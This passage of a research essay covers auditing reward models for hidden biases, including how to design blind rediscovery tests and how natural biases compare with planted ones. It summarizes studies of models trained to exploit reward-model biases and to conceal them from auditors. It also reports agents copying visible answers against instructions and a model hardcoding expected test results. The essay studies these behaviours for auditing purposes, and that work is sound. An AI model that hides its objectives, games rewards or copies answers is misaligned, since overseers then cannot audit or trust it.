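| Penalty for hedging | Partly recovered in the 2024 model, as a penalty for "I don't know" | Recovered in HH-RLHF |
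| Agreement with a mistaken user | A related preference for "You're right" in the 2024 model | Only a loose relative, the preference for optimistic framing |
| Vagueness | Not among the published features | The opposite in Community Alignment, where people favoured concrete steps |
| Options listed first | Not among the published features | Outside the search, which ignores prompts |
| Triple spacing | Not among the published features | Unlikely to occur in the data |

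The null results from *SAFER* and SARM are weak evidence against SAEs, because *SAFER* discarded features unrelated to safety and SARM published only ten examples. The two partial successes are also weak evidence for SAEs, because they come from an old model and lack a comparison with an auditor who worked without the SAE.

None of the labelled features comes from Skywork-Llama-8B. The experiments on unstable preferences examined that model, but they detected changed responses and did not name a bias. These studies therefore did not rediscover its hedging penalty, its agreement with mistaken users on mathematics or its preference for triple spaces. Behavioural methods found all the named biases described so far for that model.

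## How to set up and score a rediscovery test

The researchers who measured Skywork-Llama-8B's hedging penalty were looking for it, so their result doesn't show that an auditor who didn't know to look for it would have found it. A rediscovery test is meant to check this. The tester chooses a reward model, writes its answer key, hides the key from the auditor, sets a budget, collects a ranked list of findings, matches the list to the key, and tests any findings that don't match. The hardest part is that the auditor may already know the well-known biases.

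### The target and its key

The target should be a specific checkpoint with open weights, so that behavioural and interpretability auditors can work on the same model. A second target that differs on at least one known bias is worth the extra work, because the same list of guesses then can't fit both models.

Each entry in the key needs an attribute, a direction, a kind of prompt and a measured size. Part of a key for Skywork-Llama-8B might look like this:

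| Attribute of the response | Effect on the score | Prompts | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" | Lowers it | Questions with a known answer | Beats a plain wrong answer 27.1 points less often |
| Gives the wrong answer that the user suggested | Raises it | School mathematics the model otherwise ranks correctly | Beats the correct answer 51.0% of the time |
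| Names the option listed first | Raises it | School mathematics with the options in a sentence | 24.3-point accuracy gap between first and last |
| Puts three spaces between words | Raises it | Opinions on politics | +0.41 in one small batch, so measure again |
| Contains emojis | Does not raise it | Broad mixture | No preference found |

The emoji row is a decoy, included to catch auditors who report whatever sounds likely. Good decoys are hard to invent. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study of explanations for language models' behaviour, takes its decoys from hypotheses that an investigating model thought worth testing but that turned out to have little effect. A rediscovery test can do the same, since any search for biases also tests attributes that turn out to have little effect.

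The tester should rerun every entry before the test, because published findings can be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an automated agent to reproduce six published analyses of what particular components of language models do. One analysis described a component as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. Scoring the agent against the published description would have penalized it for reasonably doubting that description.

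### Blinding the auditor and fixing a budget

An auditor can learn what is in the key without reading it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which automated detectors looked for biases that researchers had injected into the reward. The researchers withheld from each detector the unbiased reward, the bonus for the injected bias, the indicators behind the reference answers, the private labels of the training runs, and the outputs of the other detectors. The equivalent list for a reward model would include the key, its counterfactual pairs, and any earlier auditor's report.

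The auditor should also have no web access, because the papers that document these biases are public. Telling the auditor not to look them up is not enough. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers with the key values masked. When the researchers left the values visible, some agents scored at least 15 to 20% higher by copying them despite instructions not to, often after failing several times at the real task.

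Serving the reward model under a neutral name helps a little, since an auditor that sees "Skywork" may recall what people have written about it. An auditor that uses interpretability tools will still see the architecture and may guess the model family.

The auditor needs suitable prompts, including some that list options. But if every prompt lists options, the prompts reveal the answer. A reasonable compromise is a mixed pool that covers every entry's conditions and many irrelevant ones.

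The budget should limit the number of scored responses, the money spent on language models and the number of findings submitted. The limit on findings is easy to forget and probably matters most, because a long enough list will contain every famous bias. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model can nearly always produce an approximately correct explanation of a surprising behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses. Although this is not a measurement, it is a good reason to accept ten findings instead of a hundred. Ranking the findings lets the tester score the top five separately.

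One run per auditor is too few. Haklay and colleagues averaged fifteen clusterings per task and still reported substantial variation between runs.

### How far guessing can get

Anyone who has read about reward models can say that they score long, flattering, confident answers highly, and much of that list is right for many models. Submitting it shows that a language model can recall the literature, but the test is meant to measure whether it can examine a reward model.

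Karvonen and colleagues tested a version of this problem in an appendix, using four case studies from an earlier paper that three of them co-wrote. Each case study used a natural-language autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to explain a language model's odd behaviour. In one, the model answered an English prompt in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. The researchers described each behaviour without its cause and asked two language models for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. Both models had finished training before the case studies came out, so they could not have memorized the answers. Another language model judged which hypothesis, if any, matched the published cause.

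| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the wrong language | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong output | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Plans a rhyme in advance | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Repeats an answer its own reasoning contradicts | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

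In total, the first guess matched the published cause in 57 of 80 attempts, and one of the first three guesses matched it in 74. The tool may still have helped the people who used it, since guessing alone doesn't show which guess is right. But these case studies aren't evidence that the tool produces ideas nobody would have had without it.

The test is limited because it covers four behaviours of language models and no reward models, and because people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions. The guessers also had a behaviour to explain, whereas someone guessing a reward model's biases does not. That person would surely still guess hedging and sycophancy but probably not triple spacing, though nobody seems to have checked.

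Memorization is also hard to detect by reading an agent's working. Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1, and when they asked that model directly about one well-known analysis, it recited the components and their roles from memory. During the experiment, it had never mentioned recognizing the task, had mostly used its own wording, and had given imperfect answers, so a tester would have had little reason to suspect memorization. The tester therefore has to measure how much prior knowledge helps the agent.

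### Baselines that separate knowledge from measurement

The no-access baseline measures how well the auditor could score by guessing. The tester gives the same language model the same instructions and prompts, but no reward-model scores, and asks for the same number of findings. Only the amount by which the audit outscores this baseline is evidence that the audit works.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) similarly tests whether models can write down a published formula given only the names of its variables. For 9.3% of the tasks, all the models could. The benchmark also includes altered versions of known laws. On one based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all fourteen models recovered the published form, but none recovered the full altered law. An auditor who reports "length bias" for a model that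 penalizes padding makes the same sort of mistake.

An SAE or any other interpretability method should be compared with a guess-and-test auditor, which needs only the reward model's scores. Such an auditor could guess fifty attributes, test each on counterfactual pairs and submit the ten that pass. Beating an auditor that only guesses isn't enough to justify a resource-intensive tool. Karvonen and colleagues use a roughly similar approach, measuring how much each tool improves on an agent that sees only a transcript. Wang and colleagues mention in passing that their first attempts to find undesirable SAE features that raise the reward were less fruitful than their behavioural search. This is some evidence about how the two approaches compare, though the comparison was far from controlled.

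Shuffling the scores offers another check. The tester runs the full audit but randomly reassigns the scores among the responses to each prompt. If the auditor's result hardly changes, the scores weren't contributing much. Haklay and colleagues did something similar to their agent's evidence, replacing each experimental result with

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. At lower values of α, accuracy barely fell, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise. Full shuffling (α = 1) avoids this ambiguity.

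The cleanest control changes only the target. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated laboratories, changes the hidden facts but keeps the written briefing word for word. The agent's conclusion followed the new facts in 8 of the 10 altered cases that allowed a verdict. This control is easy to run with reward models because some of them already disagree with each other.

### A worked example with opposite biases

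Fein and colleagues found that padding a correct mathematics solution can have opposite effects on different reward models. The example below is invented but borrows that contrast. Models P and Q each have four entries in the answer key, and an auditor earns a point for an entry only by getting the attribute, the direction and the conditions all right. One auditor submits the same list from the literature for both models, while the other queries the models.

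| Key entry | Effect on P's score | Effect on Q's score | Points for reciting | Points for measuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding a correct mathematics solution | Raises it | Lowers it | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Hedging a correct answer | Lowers it | Lowers it | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong mathematics answer | Raises it | Raises it | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Triple spaces in conversational prose | Raises it | Raises it | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
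| Total | | | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

The uplift from access to the models is 12.5 points. If the rule gave credit just for naming the attribute, the reciting auditor would also get 6 of 8, and the uplift would be zero. A developer who believed that auditor's report on Q might do harm by adding a length penalty to a model that already penalizes padding.

The two middle rows add little except noise, because reciting earns full marks on them. Without them, the same two auditors score 1 of 4 and 3 of 4, an uplift of 50 percentage points. This is why the key should consist mostly of recently found biases, or of biases the tester has measured but not published. The tester should use one batch of guesses to choose which entries to drop and another to calculate the baseline. If the same batch is used for both, the key will favour entries the guesser missed by chance, and the uplift will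 look too large.

A finding stays unknown only to language models trained before it appeared, so the tester must either use an older, weaker model as the auditor or keep finding new biases.

Eight entries are also too few to support a conclusion. If an auditor has an even chance of rediscovering each entry, and the entries are independent, its score has a standard deviation of about 18 points, which is larger than the 12.5-point uplift. Detecting a difference of that size would require several targets and repeated runs.

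### Matching findings to the key

Two auditors can describe the same bias in different words. In one run of the injected-bias experiment, the reward favoured self-praise, and the six detectors' labels included "compliance signaling", "structured format exploit" and "self-evaluation suffix". In another run, five of the six named the word "empower", while the sixth reported only "length optimization". A strict scorer would fail most of the labels in the self-praise run, while a lenient one might pass "length optimization" even though it doesn't mention "empower".

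Haklay and colleagues had a language model match each of the agent's explanations to one of the published ones. Each task had two to seven published explanations, so a judge choosing at random would be right 14 to 50% of the time. A judge in a rediscovery test therefore needs to be able to answer "none of these", and it should not be told which auditor wrote the finding.

Comparing the responses that two descriptions pick out is more objective. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches text classifiers for misleading shortcuts and writes each candidate as a small program that returns true or false for any text. It merges two candidates only if their descriptions are similar and their programs pick out largely the same texts. This works well for duplicates but badly when one attribute is a special case of another. If 100 responses contain invented details and 20 of those contain an unsourced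 quotation, the overlap (responses with both attributes divided by responses with either) is only 0.2, even though every such quotation is an invented detail.

It would be better to score each finding by how well a judge can use it to predict changes in the reward model's scores. For each entry, the tester sets aside counterfactual pairs from prompts where the bias holds and from prompts where it doesn't. The judge reads the finding, looks at a pair and predicts whether the attribute raises the score, lowers it or does neither. The finding earns credit if the predictions are accurate on both kinds of prompt. For example, a judge given the finding "prefers lists" would predict Skywork-Llama-8B's scores correctly on how-to guides but wrongly on the broad mixture, so the finding would fail until the auditor limited it to how-to guides. The judge also has prior knowledge, so the tester should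 record its accuracy without the finding as well.

He and colleagues use prediction as one of their measures. A judge picks which of two responses better fits an explanation, and the choice is checked against the reward model's ranking. For the reward model FsfairX, explanations from their trained 4-billion-parameter explainer gave 92% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPT-4o's. But the explainer was told which response had won before it wrote the explanation, so an explanation that only described the winner could score well. A rediscovery test therefore has to use pairs the auditor has never seen.

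### Findings that match nothing

Precision is usually defined as the share of findings that match the key. This counts every unmatched finding as an error, even though it may be new rather than false.

The remedy is to test each unmatched finding on fresh prompts, with double rewrites and the same quality standard as for the key. Suppose an auditor submits ten findings against an eight-entry key. Four match, and of the other six, fresh tests confirm three, refute two and leave one unclear. Precision is 40% if the tester counts only matches, but 70% after the tests, or 80% if the unclear finding is real. Recall stays at 4 of 8. The three new biases belong in the next version of the key, so that every auditor can be scored on them.

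The tests must be stricter than the auditor's. In Wang and colleagues' study, 17 candidates survived validation, but only 10 of those passed a stricter final test. The tester should separately record real preferences that aren't flaws, such as one for lists in recipes.

Precision also needs a baseline, because guesses can be true. In Wang and colleagues' check of seven formatting attributes, Skywork-Llama-8B favoured one on broad prompts and two on how-to guides. If about a fifth of educated guesses describe a real preference, an auditor with 20% precision does no better than guessing. Seven attributes give only a rough estimate of that rate, so the tester should run the no-access auditor's guesses through the same tests.

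### Estimating how many biases remain

Two audits of the same model can give an estimate of how many biases neither has found. Ecologists use the method to count animals: they mark the ones they catch, return later and see how many of the second catch already have marks. Suppose that a model has N biases, that one audit finds n₁ of them and another finds n₂. If the audits are independent and every bias is equally easy to find, the second audit should find the same share of the first audit's biases as of all biases, so the number found by both is m ≈ n₁ × n₂ / N. Rearranging gives

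N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If the audits find 12 and 10 biases, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16 different biases, so about 4 remain unfound.

Shared prior knowledge breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose a model has 40 biases, 10 famous and 30 obscure, and each audit finds 90% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each audit finds 9 + 3 = 12. The expected overlap is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1 famous biases and 30 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.3 obscure ones, or 8.4 in total. The estimate is therefore 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, although the model has 40. The audits overlap so much because their auditors have read the same papers, but under the formula a large overlap implies that few biases are left to find.

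The formula would give the right answer for the obscure biases alone if the inputs were exactly average, 3 × 3 / 0.3 = 30. But the two audits would usually share no obscure biases, so the formula would divide by zero.

Other errors push the estimate up. Two audits rarely make the same false findings, so these raise n₁ and n₂ without raising m. Pairing a behavioural audit with an interpretability audit also raises the estimate if each finds mainly what the other misses. The total also depends on whether an unsourced quotation and an invented detail count as one bias or two. Because so many errors push the estimate in both directions, it is useful mainly as a warning. If two audits that use different methods and different language models find few of the same biases, many biases probably remain undiscovered, but heavy overlap between two similar auditors is weak evidence that few remain.

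### How the published audits compare

No audit in the table below meets all the requirements. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for what fine-tuning changed in a language model by comparing the model's token probabilities before and after.

| Work | What it examined | Biases unnamed at the start? | Key fixed beforehand? | Main gap as a rediscovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | An unmodified reward model | Yes | No | No score for an auditor who guesses |
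| He and colleagues | Unmodified reward models | Partly | No | The explainer's training included known biases |
| Christian and colleagues | Unmodified reward models | Yes | No | The exhaustive search covers only one-token answers |
| The SAE search of 2024 | An unmodified preference model | Yes | No | No comparison with an auditor without the SAE |
| Movva and colleagues | Preference data | Yes | No | The search did not examine a reward model |
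| Ravuru and Srivastava | Text classifiers and preference data | Yes | No | No reward model tested |
| Sun and colleagues | Unmodified reward models | No, only Markdown | Not applicable | Locates a bias named in advance |
| Liu and colleagues | Unmodified reward models | No, a fixed list | Not applicable | Cannot report anything outside the list |
| *Diff Mining* | A language model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models | Yes | Yes | Planted beliefs, and the target is not a reward model |
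| The experiment with injected biases | Training runs with a modified reward | Yes | Yes | Researchers put the biases there |

Every study that fixed an answer key beforehand used planted flaws, and the open searches of unmodified reward models had no key. Wang and colleagues come closest to the full test, with partial blinding, a fixed number of candidates and held-out prompts, but they lack a key and a guesser to compare with.

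Ravuru and Srivastava say their method "rediscovers" two well-known shortcuts in classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model that proposes shortcuts never sees the labels, so it guesses from the text, and a later stage checks the guesses against the data and the classifier. This is a sound way to find shortcuts, but it can't show that the model would have proposed these two without having read about them. The method also reported no exploited shortcuts on a sentiment task, which is more reassuring because a search that always returns something would be hard to trust.

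A short search of recent preprints found no blind audit of an unmodified reward model scored against a key fixed beforehand. Someone may have run one inside a company or described one on a blog. The easiest missing piece to produce is the no-access baseline for Skywork-Llama-8B, which would take a few dozen requests to language models trained before Wang et al. and Fein et al. published. Each request would ask for ten biases, and the answers would show which entries in the key are worth keeping.

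## How natural biases compare with planted ones as a test of auditing

The blind audits with a fixed answer key have used planted flaws because researchers who train a flaw into a model can write down exactly what they put there. But a method that finds a planted flaw may not find one that arose in ordinary training. Several recent experiments suggest that planting a flaw makes it easier to find, or at least changes which tools find it.

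### A chatbot trained on fictional biases

The best-known planted test concerns reward-model biases, but the audited model was a policy (a language model that writes responses), not a reward model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained the policy to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They invented 52 biases for it to learn. In three of these, reward models favour recipes with chocolate, favour a style of variable name that Python programmers avoid, and penalize advice to see a doctor.

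The researchers first trained the model on generated documents, such as news articles and company memos, that reported these biases as fact. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, using example responses and then reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 biases. Afterwards the model also exploited the other five more often, although this second stage had not rewarded them. It also exploited new biases that it read about in a prompt. This is strong evidence that it had learned a general tendency to exploit such biases and not only a list of habits.

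The researchers also trained the model to keep its secret. One of the fictional biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to any response admitting that training flaws might affect a model's behaviour, and the reinforcement learning included prompts designed to extract the secret.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read responses, and it failed. The three successful teams all found the small set of training documents that described the biases. Their methods included looking for SAE features that were highly active on those documents and repeatedly prompting the model until its responses revealed clues. The fastest team used an SAE, but Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler search of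 the data with text embeddings would have worked too. They also found other uses of SAEs that worked better than this search.

With only four teams, of different sizes and backgrounds, the game can't rank the tools. It does suggest that access to the training data mattered a great deal, which is where the comparison with a natural bias is weakest. A reward model's preference data normally contains thousands of pairs in which the response with a list won somewhat more often, rather than an article stating that the model will favour lists. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that stating the biases outright may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data, and that some techniques may work less well when a behaviour has more diffuse causes.

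Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it. They used the same documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Their version reveals its biases less often. In the original, asking the model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero after the model was trained to resist questioning in conversation, although that training used neither technique.

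One SAE feature was more promising. It was active on the training documents and when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, all of which exploit fictional biases. The SAE was trained on the original Llama model, so an auditor wouldn't have needed to train one. But the researchers already knew what had been hidden in the model when they picked this feature out of the 20 most active. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to chemistry and technology, so an auditor without that knowledge might well have passed over it. Nobody ran an auditing game on the replication, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

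### How success depends on the way a flaw is planted

A team of people can audit a model blind only once, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated auditor, which can repeat the audit as often as needed. Its 56 targets are all versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests.

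Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers planted it with either transcripts that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either examples of good concealment alone or a stronger method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. It audited every model 16 times with each tool. These are some of the success rates over all the models:

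| What the auditor could use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

In text completion, the target continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's turn, and in prefilling, it continues a response whose first words are supplied. "Scaffolded" means another language model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. Without scaffolding, these three tools did no better than chat.

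How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the auditor's success at least as much as which tool it used. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with KTO. In the first group, the five interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the KTO models, they lowered it by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on demonstrations. Whether interpretability tools appear to help therefore depends on which of these models a benchmark includes.

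Text completion, the best tool, found the behaviour in 86.6% of audits in the easiest group, probably partly because of how the behaviour was planted. Those models had trained on 40,000 documents about their own flaw, so a model given the start of a similar document may continue with what it learned. This wouldn't work on a natural bias that no training document describes.

Answer keys that list only planted behaviours are also incomplete. Llama 3.3 70B already had flaws before any were planted, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that an auditor may report one of these and get no credit. Allowing ten guesses is also generous for a behaviour such as flattery, which an auditor could name without examining the model.

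An audit that uses an SAE can fail even when the SAE returns relevant evidence, because the auditor still has to turn that evidence into the right hypothesis. One model, for example, was trained to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE returned features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

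### The traces that fine-tuning leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, identified one reason why planted flaws can be easy to find. They studied 33 model organisms, including models trained to believe false facts, to give bad advice or to keep a word secret. For each one they calculated

δ = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before),

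using the first five tokens of 10,000 random texts that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on relevant prompts, δ should reveal little. Yet when the researchers translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the kind of organism. Adding δ to the activations while the model answered ordinary questions produced text that resembled that data. A model trained on false facts about baking, for instance, brought up cake when asked for a joke about a physicist.

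An automated auditor that saw these results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. With no prompts, it did so for 82%. An auditor without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The researchers think that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. They tested this by restoring the original activations along δ. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions of random text got better in two of the three, as one would expect if the change was harmful outside the fine-tuning data.

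Broad training like ordinary chat tuning left little or no detectable trace. A general-purpose reward model also trains on varied data, so its natural biases probably leave no comparable trace, although Minder and colleagues did not test reward models. An auditor could check this by comparing Skywork-Llama-8B with the language model it was built from to see whether the difference points to hedging or triple spaces.

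Mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably, even at one part web text to ten parts fine-tuning data. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially the small Llama model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much web text as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

### Whether a planted flaw can be made realistic

A weaker trace might only mean a weaker behaviour. To control for this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted each behaviour in several ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained 61 models directly, each with about 1 billion parameters, and another 96 to imitate the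 responses of a model that already had the behaviour.

One of their methods resembles the way a natural bias arises. The language model OLMo has public training data, including the preference pairs from its DPO stage. The researchers altered or added to some of those pairs and reran the whole stage, so the model learned the planted preference along with everything else.

These integrated models were usually among the hardest to audit. The main tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor using it identified the behaviour 10.8% of the time in the integrated models, compared with an average of 41.1% for all the directly trained models. Models trained by imitation averaged 16.3%, and those that imitated a DPO-trained model only 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that imitation removes the odd style of the original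 fine-tuning data, which might otherwise help expose the behaviour.

At equal strength, mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using the oracle, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This conflicts with the earlier study. Weaker beliefs may explain part of the reduction that Minder and colleagues saw, but probably not all of it, since beliefs weakened only slightly in two of their three models. The two studies also used different behaviours, and the newer one relied mainly on a different tool.

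A planted bias doesn't resemble a natural one just because it is hard to audit. The hedging penalty in Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, is natural, yet Fein and colleagues nearly eliminated it by deleting a single direction. A better reason to consider the integrated models realistic is that they learned the behaviour from altered preference data during a normal stage of training.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, measure realism directly. They check that the model shows the planted behaviour when it should and not otherwise, that it has kept its knowledge and its ability to chat, and that its reasoning and activations still look like the original model's. Models that do equally well on the first check can differ greatly on the others. For example, two of the cake models from the previous study showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one answered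 ordinary questions by repeating itself.

Among 19 of those models, those that had kept more general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, which translates activations in the middle of the network into words (rank correlation +0.76). So damage from planting a flaw can make it harder to find with some tools, as well as easier to find with others.

The same researchers then trained a language model to take medical shortcuts based on a patient's gender, age or race, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor examined 163 versions of the model. When it could only chat with them, it did better on versions that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (rank correlation +0.79). An ordinary reward model writes no reasoning for an auditor to read, so this help would not be available.

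The link between realism and what the tools revealed varied with the bias. For race, the bias was more visible to a tool similar to the logit lens in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49). For gender, the bias was less visible in models with better chat quality (−0.40). Wang, Bau and Wallace conclude that realism predicts how visible a planted bias will be, though they stress that these are correlations. Their conclusion seems right, but because the direction changes with the bias, nobody can use a realism score to estimate how an audit would have done on a natural bias.

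Their training advice partly contradicts the earlier recommendation. Mixing in chat data made the model's reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons, and their models already had almost no readable trace to remove. They recommend training with DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning, then averaging the trained weights with the original model's. In one model with the age bias, a mixture of 80% trained and 20% original weights kept the bias at full strength.

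### A test on behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues looked for strange behaviour in ordinary chat models instead of planting it. They found causes for it by editing prompts and tested whether interpretability tools help predict the results of those edits.

The main target was Gemma-3-27B, a chat model from Google. It answered 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30% of the time. For each case, it set a yes-or-no question that another model could use to count how often the behaviour occurred. It then ran about 10 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. The whole process cost about $2 per case.

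In one case, a user asked Gemma to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused the mistake, since it appeared in only one of 30 responses when the investigator renamed them to a and b and changed nothing else.

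The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by no more than 15. After removing vague, unreliable and confounded cases, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

A language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it saw only the conversation and the claim. In the others, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The first was an activation oracle. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text, and the third was an SAE with labelled features. The scores below are the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing:

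| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's. Karvonen and colleagues tried to overturn this result. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens, had another model optimize the prompts overnight, and repeated the test on a smaller chat model and on a reasoning model. They also restored the claims they had filtered out. The tools didn't improve scores after any of these changes.

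The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a piece of code produced by a decompiler, a program that reconstructs source code. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested a memorized association unrelated to the decompiler, and the predictor correctly changed its answer. In another case, Gemma had copied the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", from an unrelated default setting. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

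The autoencoder's descriptions left the predictor's overall accuracy roughly unchanged. They made it more likely to expect no effect, which raised its accuracy on false claims from 74% to 81% but lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%.

The researchers attribute the contrast with planted flaws to whether the relevant concept already appears in the text. When a model has been trained to keep a word secret, the word is active inside the model although it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the natural cases, the cause is already in the prompt. The tools' outputs almost always described both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three of the 479 true claims sampled.

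This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The audits of planted models required a general description of a hidden behaviour, while this test required predicting whether a specific edit would change a specific response. The tools may have failed because the behaviour was natural, because the task was different, or both. Giving the same prediction task to planted models would separate these explanations.

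The result also doesn't transfer directly to reward models. The test let the tools only read activations, because a predictor that could change the prompt or the activations could have run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the outcome. An auditor of a reward model has no reason to accept this restriction. Fein and colleagues, for example, deleted the hedging direction and measured the scores again, which the test would not have allowed. The auditor can also calculate how much a direction in the final activations contributes to the score, whereas in a chat model there is no equally direct way to connect a feature to a behaviour such as misreading a function.

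Anyone with access to the model could have found every cause in the test by editing prompts, without the tools. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and treat the result mainly as a warning about harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. They also point out that nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score, and that tools based on a model's weights might do better than ones that read activations.

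Biases in reward models have the same limitation, because an auditor can edit the response and score it again. An SAE is therefore worth using on a reward model only if it reduces the number of edits an auditor needs to try or suggests attributes the auditor wouldn't otherwise test.

### What each kind of bias can test

The two kinds of bias have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Planted bias | Natural bias |
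|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Exact for the planted bias, but omits the model's other flaws | Incomplete, and each entry needs measuring first |
| Strength | The researcher chooses it | Fixed by ordinary training |
| Representation in the model | May carry traces of the planting | The same as in the model people use |
| Prior knowledge | An invented bias is hard to guess | The auditor may have read about it |
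| Concealment | The researcher can train it in | None |

Planting a bias lets researchers control its strength, which is the most underused advantage of the method. They can train several reward models with the same bias at different strengths and find the strength below which an audit no longer detects it. Researchers can't vary a natural bias this way, but natural biases can show what strengths are realistic.

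For example, the recipe described at the start adds a sycophantic prefix to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. The resulting 94% imbalance corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.8 points, compared with 0.64 points for the natural 65.5% imbalance in list-style structure. If the researcher adds the prefix independently to a share p of the chosen responses and 1 − p of the rejected ones, the imbalance is

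p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

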